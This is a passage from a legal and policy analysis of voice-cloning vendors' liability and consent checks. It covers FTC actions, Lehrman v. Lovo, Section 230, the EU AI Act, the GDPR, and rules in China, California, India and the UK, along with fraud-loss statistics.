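A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something likely to affect their choices. The Consumer Federation of America applies this test to Speechify Studio, which asks customers to read a script aloud but accepted a recording of different words. The federation argues that customers would reasonably assume that software checks the reading, and might not trust the product if they knew it didn't. It makes much the same argument about the tick box and the name field, but this is less convincing, because most people who tick boxes online know that nobody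 checks.

The deception theory protects Speechify's customers, who see the script, but not the speaker, who never sees it. It also treats a useless check more harshly than no check. Speechify could have ended the alleged deception by deleting the script or labelling it as a recording aid, but neither change would have made speakers safer.

The unfairness test fits the speaker's problem better, because a vendor can fail it without having misled anyone. A practice is unfair if it meets three conditions:

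1. It causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.
2. They cannot reasonably avoid the injury.
3. Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it.

The second condition is the easiest to show, since a speaker who has never heard of Speechify can't keep their voice off it. On the third, the complaint argues that better checks are affordable. Speechify strengthened that argument two months later by requiring its single-use phrase from developers. Under American rules of evidence, a plaintiff generally can't use a later safety improvement to prove the earlier practice was wrongful, but can use it to show that the improvement was feasible.

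Injury is harder to prove. The complaint cites FTC figures showing that people lost $3.5 billion to impostor scams in 2025, but that total includes scams with no cloned voice. It doesn't identify anyone defrauded with a Speechify clone. Brookman told senators about a British energy executive who wired $240,000 to Hungary after a call from a fake boss, but didn't say which tool the caller had used. The test requires only a likely injury, though a regulator would have a much stronger case with a victim.

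The most useful precedent may be *FTC v. Neovi*, a 2010 federal appeals court decision. Neovi ran a website where users could create and send cheques by typing in bank account details, and it did too little to check that the accounts were theirs. The court held that this was an unfair practice, even though fraudsters had supplied the details. A cloning service also turns a user's unverified input into a finished product that other people may trust. But Neovi had carried on despite extensive evidence of fraud on its site, whereas the complaint against Speechify relies mainly on tests done for the complaint.

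### How Speechify might defend itself

The statement that the Consumer Federation of America (2026) issued with its complaint contains no reply from Speechify. It is unclear whether any regulator has opened an investigation, partly because the FTC usually keeps its investigations private.

Speechify could argue that its terms banned deceptive clones made without the speaker's explicit consent, and that a user who falsely ticks the consent box is the one breaking the law. It could also point to the many legitimate uses of cloning and say that it never promised to verify consent.

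The complaint's strongest evidence is Speechify's own marketing. On its website, Speechify said customers could "clone anyone's voice in seconds" and suggested sampling a loved one's voice. A company blog post promoted a "Barack Obama voice simulator" for uses including pranks, while Speechify named the voice "Mr. President" in the product. The complainants found no evidence of a licence from Obama. If these allegations are accurate, Speechify was offering a politician's voice while requiring customers to promise not to upload one. This is a stronger basis for a case than the failed script, because Speechify itself chose to offer the voice and no user had to get past a check.

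The complaint also argues that Speechify knew its consent check was inadequate, since Consumer Reports had questioned the company about it before publishing its March 2025 test. What a company knew matters a great deal under the FTC's current approach to companies whose customers misuse their tools.

### The FTC's position on toolmakers

In February 2024, the FTC completed a rule against impersonating governments and businesses. An earlier draft would also have banned providing the "means and instrumentalities" for impersonation. Some commenters said the draft didn't explain when the ban would apply, and suggested limiting it to suppliers with a guilty state of mind. According to *FTC Targets AI and Potentially More in Impersonation Fraud Rulemaking*, the agency left supplier liability out of the final rule, which lets it seek civil penalties only from impostors.

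The FTC immediately tried again. Citing AI deepfakes, it proposed a supplement to its *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* (2024) that would also ban the impersonation of individuals. The proposal, published on 1 March 2024, would make companies liable for providing goods or services with "knowledge or reason to know" that customers will use them for unlawful impersonation.

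The difference between the existing rule and the proposal matters for voice cloning. In two of the four scam scripts that Speechify's voices read out, the caller poses as the US Postal Service or the tax authority. In a third, the caller poses as a boss, which probably counts as impersonating a business. In the fourth, the caller poses as a grandchild asking for bail money. The existing rule doesn't cover that call because it impersonates only an individual, although the call is still fraud under other laws.

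The FTC published a hearing notice for the proposal in December 2024, a month before the administration changed. It doesn't appear to have adopted the proposal since.

A year later, the agency took a much narrower view of when toolmakers are liable. Rytr sells an AI writing assistant that could produce customer reviews. In September 2024, the FTC accused the company of providing the means to deceive people and of an unfair practice. According to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation*, the agency alleged that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews. Rytr settled that December and accepted a ban on selling review-writing services.

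The FTC cancelled the settlement on 22 December 2025, as Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) reports. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* calls it the agency's first action under a White House plan that told it to review old orders for burdens on AI. In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the agency decided that its own complaint had never described a violation. It recognised at least three situations in which a supplier can be liable for a customer's deception:

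- The supplier writes deceptive marketing material that sellers then use on consumers.
- The product is inherently deceptive.
- The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the person receiving the product will use it to break the law.

The first rarely applies to a cloning service. The second doesn't fit either, because under the order a product with a legitimate, pro-consumer use isn't inherently deceptive, and voice cloning has several such uses. That leaves knowledge, and the FTC found that Rytr's records of heavy use weren't enough, because the complaint never alleged that anyone had published the reviews or that Rytr knew or should have known that customers were using them unlawfully.

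A cloning vendor probably wouldn't meet this standard just by knowing that criminals like its product, but it might if it kept serving an account after a credible report that the owner was running scams. This gives vendors a reason not to monitor their users, since a company that does so learns things that could make it liable, while one that only shows a tick box learns very little. The phrase "reason to know" limits the advantage of ignoring misuse, but the order doesn't specify how obvious the warning signs must be.

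The FTC also rejected the unfairness claim, finding that the complaint did not show that injury was likely or that any harm outweighed the benefits. The complaint against Speechify has a stronger argument on injury, because a call that fakes a relative's voice can cost someone their savings. It would still need evidence linking such losses to Speechify.

The law firm Parker Poe's *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI Writing Tool Provider* (2025) interprets the decision as ruling out cases that rest mainly on speculative misuse by customers. The decision has less legal force than its tone suggests because Rytr agreed to the cancellation, so nobody argued the other side, and no court reviewed the reasoning. A later commission could decide differently, and state attorneys general can interpret their own laws differently.

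The order also leaves vendors responsible for their own claims, as the FTC says it will still act against companies that deceive consumers about what their AI can do. ElevenLabs' marketing claim about who can authorise a clone therefore carries more legal risk than a tick box with no such claim.

### Lehrman v. Lovo

The most detailed American ruling on a cloning company's liability concerns LOVO, which two New York voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, sued in May 2024. In *Opinion and Order*, federal judge J. Paul Oetken (2025) had to assume that their allegations were true when he decided which claims could go ahead.

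Lovo found both actors on Fiverr, a marketplace for freelance work. In October 2019, a user who was allegedly co-founder Tom Lee asked Sage to record what he called test scripts for radio advertisements, for internal use only. Lovo paid her $400. In May 2020, an anonymous user, whom Lovo's lawyers later identified as an employee, hired Lehrman for $1,200. At Lehrman's request, the user guaranteed that the recordings would be used only for the user's research project.

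Three years later, the actors heard what sounded like Lehrman narrating a podcast about the Hollywood strikes. The podcast's makers had used a Lovo subscription. The actors then discovered that Lovo was selling Lehrman's voice as "Kyle Snow", allegedly the software's default voice, and Sage's as "Sally Coleman". Lovo replied that it had permission, that sales of the two voices were negligible, and that it had removed them. The actors said the voices were still available.

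On 10 July 2025, Oetken let some claims proceed and dismissed the rest:

| Claim | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Survived | The Fiverr messages plausibly set limits on use, and screen names could count as signatures |
| New York Civil Rights Law | Survived | "Voice" in the statute includes a digital copy |
| New York consumer protection law | Survived | Lovo allegedly sold subscribers commercial rights that it didn't have |
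| Copyright, playing Sage's actual recording in promotions | Survived | Lovo allegedly copied the recording without a licence for that use |
| Copyright, training the model | Dismissed, with permission to try again | The actors hadn't explained how training works |
| Copyright, the cloned speech | Dismissed | Copyright in a recording doesn't prevent imitation of its sound |
| Federal trademark law, false association | Dismissed | The voices were the actors' product, not a brand identifying its source |
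| Federal trademark law, false advertising | Dismissed | A false claim to hold a licence isn't a claim about a product's characteristics |
| Fraud | Dismissed | It repeated the contract claim and showed no recoverable loss |
| Unjust enrichment, conversion and unfair competition | Dismissed | The Civil Rights Law displaces such claims |

The Civil Rights Law claim matters most for other speakers. The statute bans using a living person's voice for advertising or trade in New York without that person's written consent. Lovo argued that the law didn't cover digital copies of living people because a 2021 amendment mentions only digital copies of the dead. Oetken rejected this argument because New York courts had already applied the law to computer-generated images, and he saw no reason to treat voices differently.

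The deadline for suing is normally one year from first publication, which could have ended the claim. But a clone keeps producing new recordings, and Oetken thought it plausible that these restarted the one-year period. Without that reasoning, a speaker who discovered a clone after two years might have no claim, even if people were still using it.

A consent box ticked by someone other than the speaker plainly does not meet the requirement for the speaker's written consent. Even a genuine spoken statement, like those that OpenAI and Murf require, might not count as written, although a vendor could easily ask the speaker to sign something as well.

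The ruling doesn't establish that a vendor is liable when a user gets past its consent check. Lovo itself allegedly obtained the recordings under false pretences, made the clones and advertised them. When a user secretly clones a neighbour's voice, the vendor sells the user a subscription but doesn't use the neighbour's voice to attract customers. The neighbour could argue that generating speech for a paying user is a use for trade, but the vendor would have a much better defence than Lovo had.

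Oetken noted that Lovo's subscribers could also be liable under the Civil Rights Law if they used the actors' voices. Even a podcast producer who does not intend to deceive anyone therefore has a reason to prefer a vendor that can prove consent.

The case stopped before trial. According to Lovo's *Notice of Bankruptcy* (2026), the company filed for liquidation under Chapter 7 of the bankruptcy code on 27 May 2026, which automatically halted lawsuits against it. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Berkeley-based AI company Lovo files for bankruptcy* (2026) reproduces Oetken's order pausing the case and postponing all deadlines. Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that the order came on 28 May, less than three weeks before a scheduled hearing on a new motion to dismiss. Miami Herald's *AI voice cloning firm Lovo Inc. collapses in Chapter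 7 bankruptcy* dates the order to 11 June, which can't be right because Bloomberg Law had already reported it in May.

A right to sue does little for speakers if the vendor can't pay. Lovo's petition estimated its assets at $245,224 and its liabilities at $17,788. The liabilities presumably include little or nothing for the actors' claims. Lehrman and Sage wanted to represent every actor whose voice Lovo had used without permission, and the company had advertised that it built its software from "1000s of voices". If 1,000 people shared everything left after the listed debts, each would get about $227 before legal costs.

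### The suit against ElevenLabs

In August 2024, audiobook narrators Karissa Vacker and Mark Boyett, along with an author and publishers, sued ElevenLabs in federal court in Delaware. They alleged that the company had used recordings of their audiobooks without permission and that two of its stock voices, "Bella" and "Adam", copied the narrators' own. The claims included misusing the narrators' voices and breaking the technical locks on copyrighted audiobooks.

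The case ended in a settlement, so no court decided whether ElevenLabs had done what the narrators alleged. Like the Lovo case, it concerned voices that the vendor itself offered. Tick boxes and voice captchas would have made no difference, because those checks apply to customers.

### Tennessee's ELVIS Act and the NO FAKES bill

Some lawmakers have tried to make toolmakers directly liable. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which took effect in July 2024, protects everyone's voice, famous or not. One provision makes people liable for publishing someone's voice when they know that person didn't authorise it. Another applies to anyone who makes available a tool whose primary purpose or function is producing people's voices or likenesses without authorisation.

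Most cases will probably depend on the words "primary purpose or function". A general cloning service can argue that its main purpose is authorised narration and dubbing, and present its consent check as evidence. A speaker might answer that the relevant tool is the individual clone, whose only function is to produce that person's voice. If a court accepted this, the vendor could no longer use its legitimate customers as a defence, but it could still argue that it didn't know the speaker had refused.

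The Consumer Federation's request to Tennessee's attorney general relies on the provision about publishing a voice and doesn't make the tool argument. The Federation claims that Speechify knew, or should have known, that users were cloning voices without permission. The Obama voice fits the provision fairly well, since Speechify itself allegedly offered it to the public. A private user's clone fits less well, because "should have known" may not amount to the knowledge the Act requires.

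The federal NO FAKES bill would give everyone in the country a right to control digital copies of their voice and likeness. Its sponsors reintroduced it in April 2025, but it had not become law by the end of that year. Like Tennessee's law, it targets products primarily designed to make unauthorised copies. Whether a product is covered also depends on whether it has other significant commercial uses and how the company markets it. Most large cloning services would probably fall outside this definition, but one that advertised cloning anybody's voice without permission could be covered.

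Neither measure specifically requires a vendor to verify consent. A careful vendor could still use its consent check to show what its product is for, which gives vendors some reason to have a good check.

### Does Section 230 protect cloning services?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law, is online services' main defence against lawsuits over what their users post. It bars courts from treating a service as the publisher or speaker of information provided by "another information content provider". But the law defines that provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, so a vendor loses this protection if it helped create the cloned speech.

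The Consumer Federation argues that Speechify helps create the recordings. A user uploads a few seconds of audio and types some words, and Speechify's model produces a new recording. In its complaint, the Consumer Federation contrasts this with older cases in which a website only displayed what somebody had written. It also cites *Lemmon v. Snap*, a 2021 appeals court decision that allowed a claim over a speed display in Snapchat that allegedly encouraged dangerous driving. Snap's duty to design a safe product didn't depend on anything a user had published, and the Consumer Federation says the same of a duty to check for consent.

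A vendor would reply that the user chose the speaker, supplied the recording and wrote every word. The complaint also relies on *Roommates.com*, a 2008 decision in which an appeals court denied immunity to a housing website that required users to state discriminatory preferences. But the court said that a service doesn't lose its immunity merely by offering neutral tools that some users misuse. Cloning software works the same way whether or not the speaker gave permission, so arguably everything unlawful about the result comes from the user.

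The Consumer Federation probably has the better argument about the audio. "Grandma, it's me" is harmless until it is spoken in the grandson's voice, which the vendor's software produces. The vendor's argument is stronger when a claim concerns only the words, such as a false accusation that the user typed. Courts have not settled how Section 230 applies to AI-generated speech.

The complaint is less convincing on Section 230's exceptions. It quotes a sentence that lets states enforce laws consistent with the section, but the next sentence in the statute bars liability under inconsistent state laws, so the quotation doesn't settle whether the state's claims can proceed. The complaint also cites the exception for federal criminal law, which doesn't help a state attorney general bringing a civil case.

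Another exception covers intellectual property, and federal appeals courts disagree about what it includes. One has held that it includes state laws protecting a person's likeness, while another limits it to federal intellectual property. A speaker's claim under a state voice law could therefore survive in one part of the country and fail in another. The NO FAKES bill would avoid this problem for claims brought under it, because it would be classified as an intellectual property law.

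### Why the FCC's ruling reaches callers

In February 2024, less than three weeks after the fake Biden robocall, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. That law generally bans calls using an artificial or prerecorded voice unless the recipient has agreed in advance. Recipients can sue for $500 per unlawful call, and a court can triple that if the violation was deliberate.

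This particular law requires consent from the people who are called, but not from the person whose voice is cloned. Calls to people who never agreed to them are therefore unlawful even if an actor licensed the cloned voice.

The law applies to whoever makes the call, so a company that only generates the audio, such as ElevenLabs or Speechify, would not normally be liable under it for a customer's robocall, however weak the consent check was. The risk is greater for a company that supplies both the voice and the telephone system, such as HighLevel, whose customers can give a cloned voice to an automated telephone agent. The FCC has previously said that a platform can count as the caller if it is closely enough involved in placing the call.

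## Which rules require consent checks or labels?

A law can require a cloning vendor to get the speaker's consent, to mark its audio so software can recognise it, or to make sure listeners know a voice is synthetic. Governments have mostly chosen marking and disclosure, which don't stop an impostor from cloning a stranger's voice.

| Duty | Rule | What it requires | In force | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
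| Consent | EU AI Act, Article 5 as amended | Safeguards against realistic sexual audio of people who haven't consented | 2 December 2026 | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| Consent | EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 9 | Usually explicit consent before using a voiceprint to identify someone | May 2018 | €20 million or 4% of turnover |
| Consent | China's deep synthesis provisions | Vendors must prompt users to get consent from the person whose voice they edit | January 2023 | Set by other laws |
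| Consent | Denmark's law on digital imitations | Consent before publishing a realistic imitation of someone | Reported as passed by August 2026 | Removal and compensation |
| Marking | EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Machine-readable marks and a way to detect them | 2 August 2026, or 2 December for existing systems | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| Marking | California's AI Transparency Act | Hidden marks and a free detector, for large vendors | 2 August 2026 | $5,000 per violation per day |
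| Marking and disclosure | China's labelling measures | Hidden metadata and an audible or visible label | September 2025 | Set by other laws |
| Marking and disclosure | India's 2026 rules on synthetic media | Metadata and a spoken notice at the start | February 2026 | Loss of immunity for users' content |
| Disclosure | EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | Professional users must disclose deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of turnover |

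### Cloned audio under the EU AI Act

Under Article 50 of the AI Act, a "provider", such as a cloning vendor, must mark synthetic audio in a machine-readable format. A "deployer", such as a company that uses a clone in an advertisement, must disclose a deepfake to its audience. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 50*, doesn't require either to check that the speaker consented.

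Article 50 of the EU's AI Act could cover single-purpose tools such as voice cloners as well as large general-purpose models, according to *EU finalises transparency rules for AI generated content*, a summary by the law firm Paul Weiss. It also applies to American vendors if people use their output in the EU, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

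Both duties took effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July, gave vendors until 2 December to start marking the output of systems already on the market. Professional users still had to disclose a cloned voice from August, even if the vendor wasn't yet marking it. The amendment also postponed the Act's rules for "high-risk" AI to December 2027 and August 2028, but those rules don't ordinarily cover voice cloning.

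ElevenLabs introduced its watermark less than two months before the marking duty began, which suggests that the law had some effect, though the company may have had other reasons.

The Commission issued guidelines on Article 50 in July 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026) reports that, under these guidelines, producing realistic speech in a specific person's voice goes beyond the "standard editing" that the Act exempts from marking. The guidelines do exempt customised voices that help people with disabilities communicate, as long as the AI doesn't alter the meaning. This exemption probably covers people who speak through a clone of their old voice.

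A voluntary code of practice gives more detail. The Commission released the final version on 10 June, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). Orrick lists what it asks of companies that sign:

- Vendors add both signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark to audio that people will share online.
- They offer a detector, normally free, which explains in plain language whether it found metadata, a watermark or something else.
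- They make their detectors work with one another by 2 February 2027.
- Professional users open an audio deepfake with a short spoken disclaimer, and repeat it at intervals in long or live audio.

The third commitment could spare people from trying one company's detector after another. The obligations of a vendor that doesn't sign the code are less clear. According to the law firm Covington, a May draft of the guidelines said that no single marking technique was good enough. Orrick reads the final version as letting vendors choose one technique or several, provided the result is effective, interoperable, robust and reliable. Independent tests of watermarks suggest that robustness will be the hardest of these requirements to meet.

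The disclosure duty does little against impostors. It excludes personal use, so someone who fakes a neighbour's voice out of spite doesn't have to disclose it. The Commission counts an activity as professional if a person regularly profits from it, so a career fraudster would have to disclose at the start of each call that the voice is synthetic, but is unlikely to comply.

### Consent for sexual audio

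The July amendment also added a consent rule to the AI Act. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate realistic sexual material of an identifiable person without that person's "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". The ban covers audio, and according to the amendment's preamble, realistic material includes a credible imitation of someone's voice.

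A general cloning service doesn't break this rule just because its model could produce such audio. The ban applies to a vendor in two situations:

1. The system's purpose is to make this material.
2. The material is a foreseeable and reproducible result of using the system, and the vendor lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent it and to correct misuse.

Most cloning services would have to worry about the second. If any user can clone a colleague's voice from a recorded meeting and type a sexual script, it is easy to foresee that someone will make sexual audio without the colleague's consent. The vendor could add a consent check, but the preamble also suggests content filters, usage restrictions and abuse monitoring. A service that reliably blocked sexual scripts could probably comply while still accepting a ticked box as proof of consent for everything else.

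The preamble says that systems built to make sexual material should be distributed in ways that allow "reliable collection and demonstration of consent". This is the closest EU AI law comes to requiring verification. The preamble doesn't specify a method, and preambles guide how a law is interpreted but don't create duties themselves.

### Does a consent check need consent?

The GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, defines biometric data as data from technical processing that allows or confirms the unique identification of a person. Article 9 bans using such data to identify people unless an exception applies, and the obvious one here is explicit consent.

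A voice captcha or spoken consent check usually compares two voiceprints. If the vendor uses the comparison to confirm that a named person agreed, Article 9 very probably applies. A vendor could argue that it identifies nobody because it only tests whether two anonymous recordings match. That argument is weaker if the vendor also has the speaker's name, as Speechify's procedure requires.

An honest user can easily consent to the comparison while reading the prompt. But when an impostor uploads somebody else's voice, the vendor has to process that person's voiceprint to discover that they haven't consented. Blocklists raise a similar problem, because the vendor has to keep voiceprints of politicians and celebrities who may never have agreed. In these cases, the vendor would need an exception other than consent, such as substantial public interest, which depends on a specific basis in EU or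 national law.

A vendor that wants to avoid questions about data protection law has a reason to prefer a tick box, which involves no biometrics, to a voice comparison. A regulator might well accept a comparison if the vendor promptly deletes the results, and it would be perverse if the law discouraged vendors from protecting people's voices.

Cloning itself fits more easily under the GDPR's ordinary rules. A recording of an identifiable person is personal data, so a vendor needs a legal basis for using it. When that basis is consent, Article 7 requires the organisation responsible to be able to demonstrate that the person agreed, and a box ticked by somebody else is weak evidence of that. However, a vendor can claim another basis, such as legitimate interests, or argue that it only processes the recording for a business customer, who is responsible for it.

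### China's consent prompt

China has the most direct rule on consent in the table. Article 14 of its deep synthesis provisions, in force since 10 January 2023, covers services that can edit faces, voices and other biometric information. The vendor must prompt users to notify the person whose information they are editing and to get that person's separate consent. "Separate" means consent to this specific use, not to general terms.

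China's rule is strict about what the speaker must agree to, but it requires little of the vendor in checking that they did. The user must get the consent, and the vendor only has to remind them. ElevenLabs' tick box for instant clones already asks users to confirm that they have consent, so to comply it might need little more than an added sentence about notifying the speaker.

The provisions are much stricter about the user's identity. Vendors must verify their users, for example by mobile or identity card number, and can't let unverified people publish content, so misuse is easier to trace.

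China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025. Synthetic audio must have a spoken notice, a distinctive rhythm, or a clear label on the screen where people play it. The accompanying national standard sets the rhythm as short-long, short-short, which is Morse code for "AI". Vendors must also put details of the provider and a content number in the file's metadata. A user can ask for a file without the audible label, but must accept responsibility for labelling it, and the vendor must keep a record of the request for at least six months.

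Speakers can also sue in China, where the Civil Code extends the protection of a person's likeness to their voice. In April 2024, the Beijing Internet Court ruled for a voice actor in a case against two companies. A media company had given the actor's audiobook recordings to a software company, which used them to build a text-to-speech voice. The court held that rights in the recordings didn't include permission to make an AI version of the voice, and ordered the two companies to pay 250,000 yuan, about $35,000. As in the American case against Lovo, the companies themselves had offered the actor's voice for sale.

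### California and India

California's AI Transparency Act covers companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly visitors or users. It was due to start in January 2026, but the state delayed it to 2 August that year. These companies must put a hidden mark in audio that identifies the provider, the system, the time of creation and the individual file. They must also offer the public a free detector and let users add a disclosure that people can perceive.

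The Act also requires a company that licenses its model to make the licensee keep the marking function, and to revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that the licensee has removed it. A marketing platform that offers another company's cloning model therefore isn't free to switch the marks off. The penalty is $5,000 a day, or about $1.8 million for a single violation that lasts a year.

India's amended rules for online intermediaries took effect on 20 February 2026. They require services that let people create synthetic audio to open the audio with a prominent spoken notice and, where technically feasible, embed permanent metadata. A draft from October 2025 would have required the notice to fill the first 10% of the audio, but the government dropped the fixed share from the final version.

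Besides labels, the Indian rules require services to use reasonable technical measures to stop users from creating audio that falsely depicts a person's voice or statements in a way likely to deceive. This comes close to protecting the speaker, but the test is deception rather than consent. A fake endorsement could break the rule even if the speaker had agreed to be cloned, while an openly labelled clone might not break it even if the speaker had refused.

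A service that ignores the rules risks losing its immunity from liability for what its users post. That risk may matter less to a cloning vendor than to a social media platform, since it is uncertain whether a company whose model generates the speech has that immunity.

Even without these rules, Indian courts have acted against voice tools. In July 2024, the Bombay High Court temporarily barred several companies from exploiting the singer Arijit Singh's voice, including through AI tools that could make other people's recordings sound like him. Unlike Singh, most speakers aren't famous enough to find out about such tools and pay lawyers.

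### Campaigns for a right in one's own voice

British law gives people no general right to own their voice. CMS's *When AI steals your voice, UK law is silent* (2026) describes a patchwork of copyright, data protection, trade marks and passing off. Passing off protects a trader's established reputation against misleading imitation, so it mostly helps the very famous. Trade marks are narrow too. Taylor Swift applied to register the phrases "Hey, it's Taylor" and "Hey, it's Taylor Swift", but registration wouldn't give her ownership of the sound of her voice.

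In March 2026, the UK government promised to consult on digital replicas that summer (Parallel Parliament, 2026). One option was a new "personality right", according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. On 28 August, more than 80 performers, including Nicola Coughlan and Hugh Bonneville, backed the Save Our Voices campaign. *Hollywood stars back UK campaign against AI voice cloning* (The News International, 2026) reports that the group launched a petition and wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham.

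The campaign's website, Save Our Voices Now, makes three demands:

- Every person should own their voice as intellectual property.
- The AI developer, not the individual, should have to prove consent.
- British courts should be able to enforce the right against any platform serving British users, wherever it is based.

The second demand, that vendors prove consent, would do most to change how they check for it. At present a speaker has to discover the clone, work out who made it and show that it was unlawful. If the vendor had to prove consent, a tick box would give it only the word of the user accused of impersonation. A recorded statement or signed agreement would be much stronger evidence. The law wouldn't need to prescribe a check, because vendors with weak ones would face a greater risk of liability.

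Treating a voice as property has a drawback, since people can usually sell property. An ownership right that speakers could sign away wouldn't have helped the voice actors in Hutiri and colleagues' study who had agreed to unlimited AI use.

On 30 November, Equity, the British performers' union, proposed personality rights that would let people object to unauthorised replicas of their voice, appearance, mannerisms or movement, according to Inquisitr's *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica rights* (2026). Equity said more than 5,000 members had signed its open letter, and the signatories want the rights to cover the general public. The letter says people currently have no protections, which overstates a real gap, given the patchwork of protections that CMS describes.

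The UK government has moved slowly. On 1 September, it said again that it would consult (Figueiredo, *UK govt to consult on AI digital replicas*, 2026). In a letter six weeks later, Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the parliamentary committee for culture and digital affairs, asked when the consultation would open and which minister was responsible for the subject (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026).

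Campaigners often point to Denmark, which planned to amend its copyright law to protect everyone's face, body and voice from realistic digital imitation. Harbottle & Lewis' *AI, deepfakes and the protection of personality rights*, a law firm commentary written before mid-March 2026, calls the amendment a proposal, while The News International reported in August that it had passed. Both could be correct if Denmark adopted the amendment in between.

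According to The News International, the law lets people demand the removal of unauthorised AI content and seek compensation. The Danish proposal covered imitations made available to the public, so a speaker could act against a fake advertisement or a posted song. It would be less useful against a fraudster who plays a clone to one person over the phone, and it didn't require vendors to check anything before making a clone.

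### Does any rule specify how to verify consent?

None of the rules in the table specifies how a cloning vendor should verify a speaker's consent. China requires a prompt, the EU's rule on sexual material requires reasonable safeguards, and the GDPR requires proof in some circumstances but doesn't specify what form it should take. Tennessee's ELVIS Act and the proposed NO FAKES bill in the US Congress don't prescribe a check either. Marking rules are far more specific and cover details such as the fields in a file's metadata and the rhythm of a beep.

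Regulators may prefer marks partly because one rule can cover images, video, music and speech, and an inspector can test compliance by generating a file and examining it. Testing a consent check, by contrast, requires volunteers, repeated attempts and a decision about how many failures to tolerate. Marks also interfere less with legitimate customers, who may never notice them.

A law that requires a particular check can also become outdated. A law requiring a spoken script in early 2024 would have mandated a check that researchers beat with synthetic speech that May. A better rule would require the vendor to show that the speaker took part, to a standard that rises with the technology. The EU's preamble on sexual material takes roughly this approach, since it measures safeguards against the state of the art and calls for them to demonstrably reduce misuse.

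### What mandates could cost

Compliance costs weigh more heavily on small firms, because a watermark or voice-matching system costs about the same to build for a thousand customers as for a million. The EU's AI Act makes some allowance for this. It takes the cost of implementation into account and lets vendors use another company's marking system, although they remain responsible for the result. It also caps fines for smaller firms at the lower of its two limits, so a vendor with a turnover of €5 million could be fined at most €150,000 for failing to mark its audio.

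California exempts services with fewer than a million monthly users. That exemption makes sense for hidden marks, but it would be a poor design for a consent mandate because an impostor could choose an exempt service.

Hugging Face offers free code for a basic consent check, so adding one probably needn't be expensive. The harder costs are lost sales and wages for staff who help people who can't read a prompt aloud. A mandate would at least impose those costs on every competitor it covered.

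The loss of anonymity is a more serious objection, though it applies mainly to consent checks. A mark can identify the vendor and the file without naming the user, and California prohibits its required detectors from revealing users' personal information. But proving that a particular person consented usually means linking a name to a voice, and perhaps to an identity document. Someone who only wants to clone their own voice for an anonymous podcast would have to give the vendor their name as well as their voice. China goes further by requiring verification of every user. A government that could demand those records could use them to find a satirist.

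Mandates are also hard to enforce on models that people download. The AI Act's marking duty applies to free and open-source systems, so a developer can't avoid it by publishing the code. But users with a copy on their own computer can delete the code that adds the watermark or checks for consent. Regulators can't recall those copies, although they can order a hosted service such as ElevenLabs to change its sign-up page. Under the EU's amendment, which specifically mentions open-source releases, what counts as a reasonable response to misuse depends on how a developer releases its system.

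## Do the checks reduce harm when other cloning tools exist?

Nobody has measured whether consent checks reduce harm from cloned voices. Measuring this would require a count of harmful clones, some idea of which tools made them, and an estimate of what offenders would have done if a service had turned them away. None of these exists, so arguments for or against the checks rely on a few well-documented incidents and some arithmetic.

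### What the loss figures count

People reported losing $3.5 billion to imposter scams in 2025, nearly three times the 2020 total, according to the FTC. The 2025 figure covers scams that reach people by text, email, social media and search results as well as by phone. About $1 billion went to scammers posing as businesses and $920 million to those posing as the government. Reports of government imposters rose by 40%, which the FTC (2026) attributes partly to text messages about unpaid road tolls, a scam that involves no voice.

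The FBI now counts complaints that mention AI. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 22,364, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of all losses in the report. Investment scams account for $632 million of that. The only category the FBI defines by voice cloning is the "distress" scam, in which a caller imitates a loved one in trouble. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to it.

That $5 million is probably too low. It depends on victims recognising a clone, and the FBI acknowledges that many victims of investment scams don't realise how much AI was involved. *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (ABC News, 2026) reports that in November 2026 US prosecutors accused three people of using AI to impersonate company executives and defraud businesses of nearly $130 million. That is more than four times the $30 million in AI-related losses that the FBI counted for all business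 email compromise in 2025. The alleged frauds may fall in other years or countries, but a single case of this size suggests that the official total could be very incomplete.

The $893 million could also be too high a measure of AI's role, since a complaint about a fake investment that merely advertised an AI trading program might count as AI-related. The FBI's tables for older victims have no AI figures for 2023 or 2024, so they can't show a trend.

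Neither agency's figures identify the cloning service, and a victim who has only heard a voice on the phone couldn't supply that information anyway.

Private estimates are even less reliable. *Prepared Testimony of Matthew F. Ferraro* (2026) cites a late-2024 survey by Hiya, which sells protection against scam calls. Hiya estimated that 26% of UK residents had received a call from a cloned voice in the previous year, and that 35% of those people had lost money. That would mean about 9% of UK residents lost money to a cloned voice in a single year, which is hard to believe. Respondents also had to judge whether the voice was a clone, and listening experiments show that people are bad at this.

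Ferraro also cites a forecast by the consulting firm Deloitte that generative AI could push US fraud losses from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion by 2027. Senator Hassan used the same forecast in her letters to vendors. But the 2023 figure is close to the $12.5 billion in losses from all cybercrime reported to the FBI that year, so the forecast seems to cover online fraud in general rather than fraud that depends on AI.

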